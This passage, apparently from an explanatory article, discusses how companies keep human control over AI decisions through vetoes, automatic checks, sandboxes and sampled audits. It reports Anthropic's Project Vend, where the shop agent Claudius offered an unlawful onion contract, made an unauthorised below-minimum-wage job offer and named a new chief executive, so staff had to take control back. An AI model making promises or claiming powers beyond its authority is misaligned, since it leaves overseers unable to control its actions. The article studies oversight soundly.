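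Workload is a poor guide to which decisions need a veto, because an overloaded developer may hand AI a database migration as readily as a spelling correction. Choudhuri and colleagues want employers to separate drudgery, which AI can take over with little loss, from hard work that builds judgement. If AI does both, they warn, people may keep their job titles but no longer understand what they approve, which would make their veto nominal.

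They also recommend that an optional veto should require real engagement before a change takes effect. Requiring this for every change would amount to prior approval again, with all its drawbacks. The requirement makes more sense for the few changes that are hard to reverse.

### What people had to correct in an AI-run shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested an AI agent with much wider powers than a scheduling program has. For about a month in early 2025, a version of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work.

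Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist and let people talk it into discounts. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A manager with a veto would have had to block the same mistake repeatedly.

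The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models and better tools, and the business largely stopped losing money. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before buying anything, but it could still make promises in chat. It was ready to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions until an employee explained that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. It had no authority to hire anyone, but it offered another employee work as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also announced that a member of staff had become chief executive, and the people running the project had to take control back.

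The check on purchases did not stop the onion deal or the job offer, because Claudius made both before any payment. Colleagues who happened to see the messages stepped in. So a company that reviews its agents' spending also has to limit what they can promise.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. The boss refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. A fixed procedure worked better. Claudius had to look up a new product's price and delivery time before giving a quote, and it then quoted higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery times.

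These were 2025 models, and many of the customers were trying to trick them, so a current agent in an ordinary shop would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the gap between payments and promises would exist with any model.

### Too many decisions to review

Some systems make decisions too quickly for people to review them all. A pricing program that makes one decision a second makes 604,800 a week. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 864 people working 35 hours a week, and most prices would be out of date before anyone had read them. Even a single agent can take up a lot of a reviewer's time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that some users let the programming agent run for more than forty minutes at a time, and anyone who wanted to approve each command would have to stay at the screen throughout.

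Supporters of automation can reply that people can stay in control without reviewing each decision, by setting limits beforehand, auditing a sample afterwards and changing the system when the audit finds a problem. People then use their judgement when they have time to do so, and the same rules apply to everybody.

Software can also do the checking. In Anthropic's test, people rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. An automatic check blocked 89% and did not get worse as sessions grew longer, according to Hyrax. Anthropic also says that business customers who use the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes. These customers may already have been more productive, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is a strong argument against asking people to approve a long stream of commands.

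Limits have drawbacks too. A sandbox confines an agent's tools to an isolated area. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure the sandbox for every new capability. A limit can also block good decisions. At Zalando, managers' overrides may have helped partly because managers could change prices by more than the algorithm's cap allowed.

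An audit finds harm only after it has happened, so its value depends on how quickly it leads to action. Suppose a fault raises the share of bad invoice payments from 2% to 10%, costing the company an extra €400,000 a week, or about €57,000 a day. If auditors check 100 random payments every day and pause the program when they find six or more bad ones, they have about a 94% chance of catching the fault on the first day. They would raise a false alarm on one or two days in a hundred. This assumes that they recognise every bad payment and have the authority to pause the program. If they have to wait for a monthly meeting, the company could lose well over a million euros first.

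Money can't fully make up for a wrongful dismissal, as it can for a bad payment. A company that audits 1% of automated dismissals may learn that its program is unfair to older workers and correct it, but most of the people already dismissed will never have their cases reviewed. Limits and audits therefore can't replace a person who considers each case before the decision takes effect. Most companies dismiss few enough people to afford this. If a company had too many dismissals to review, the number would itself be a reason to stop the program and investigate.
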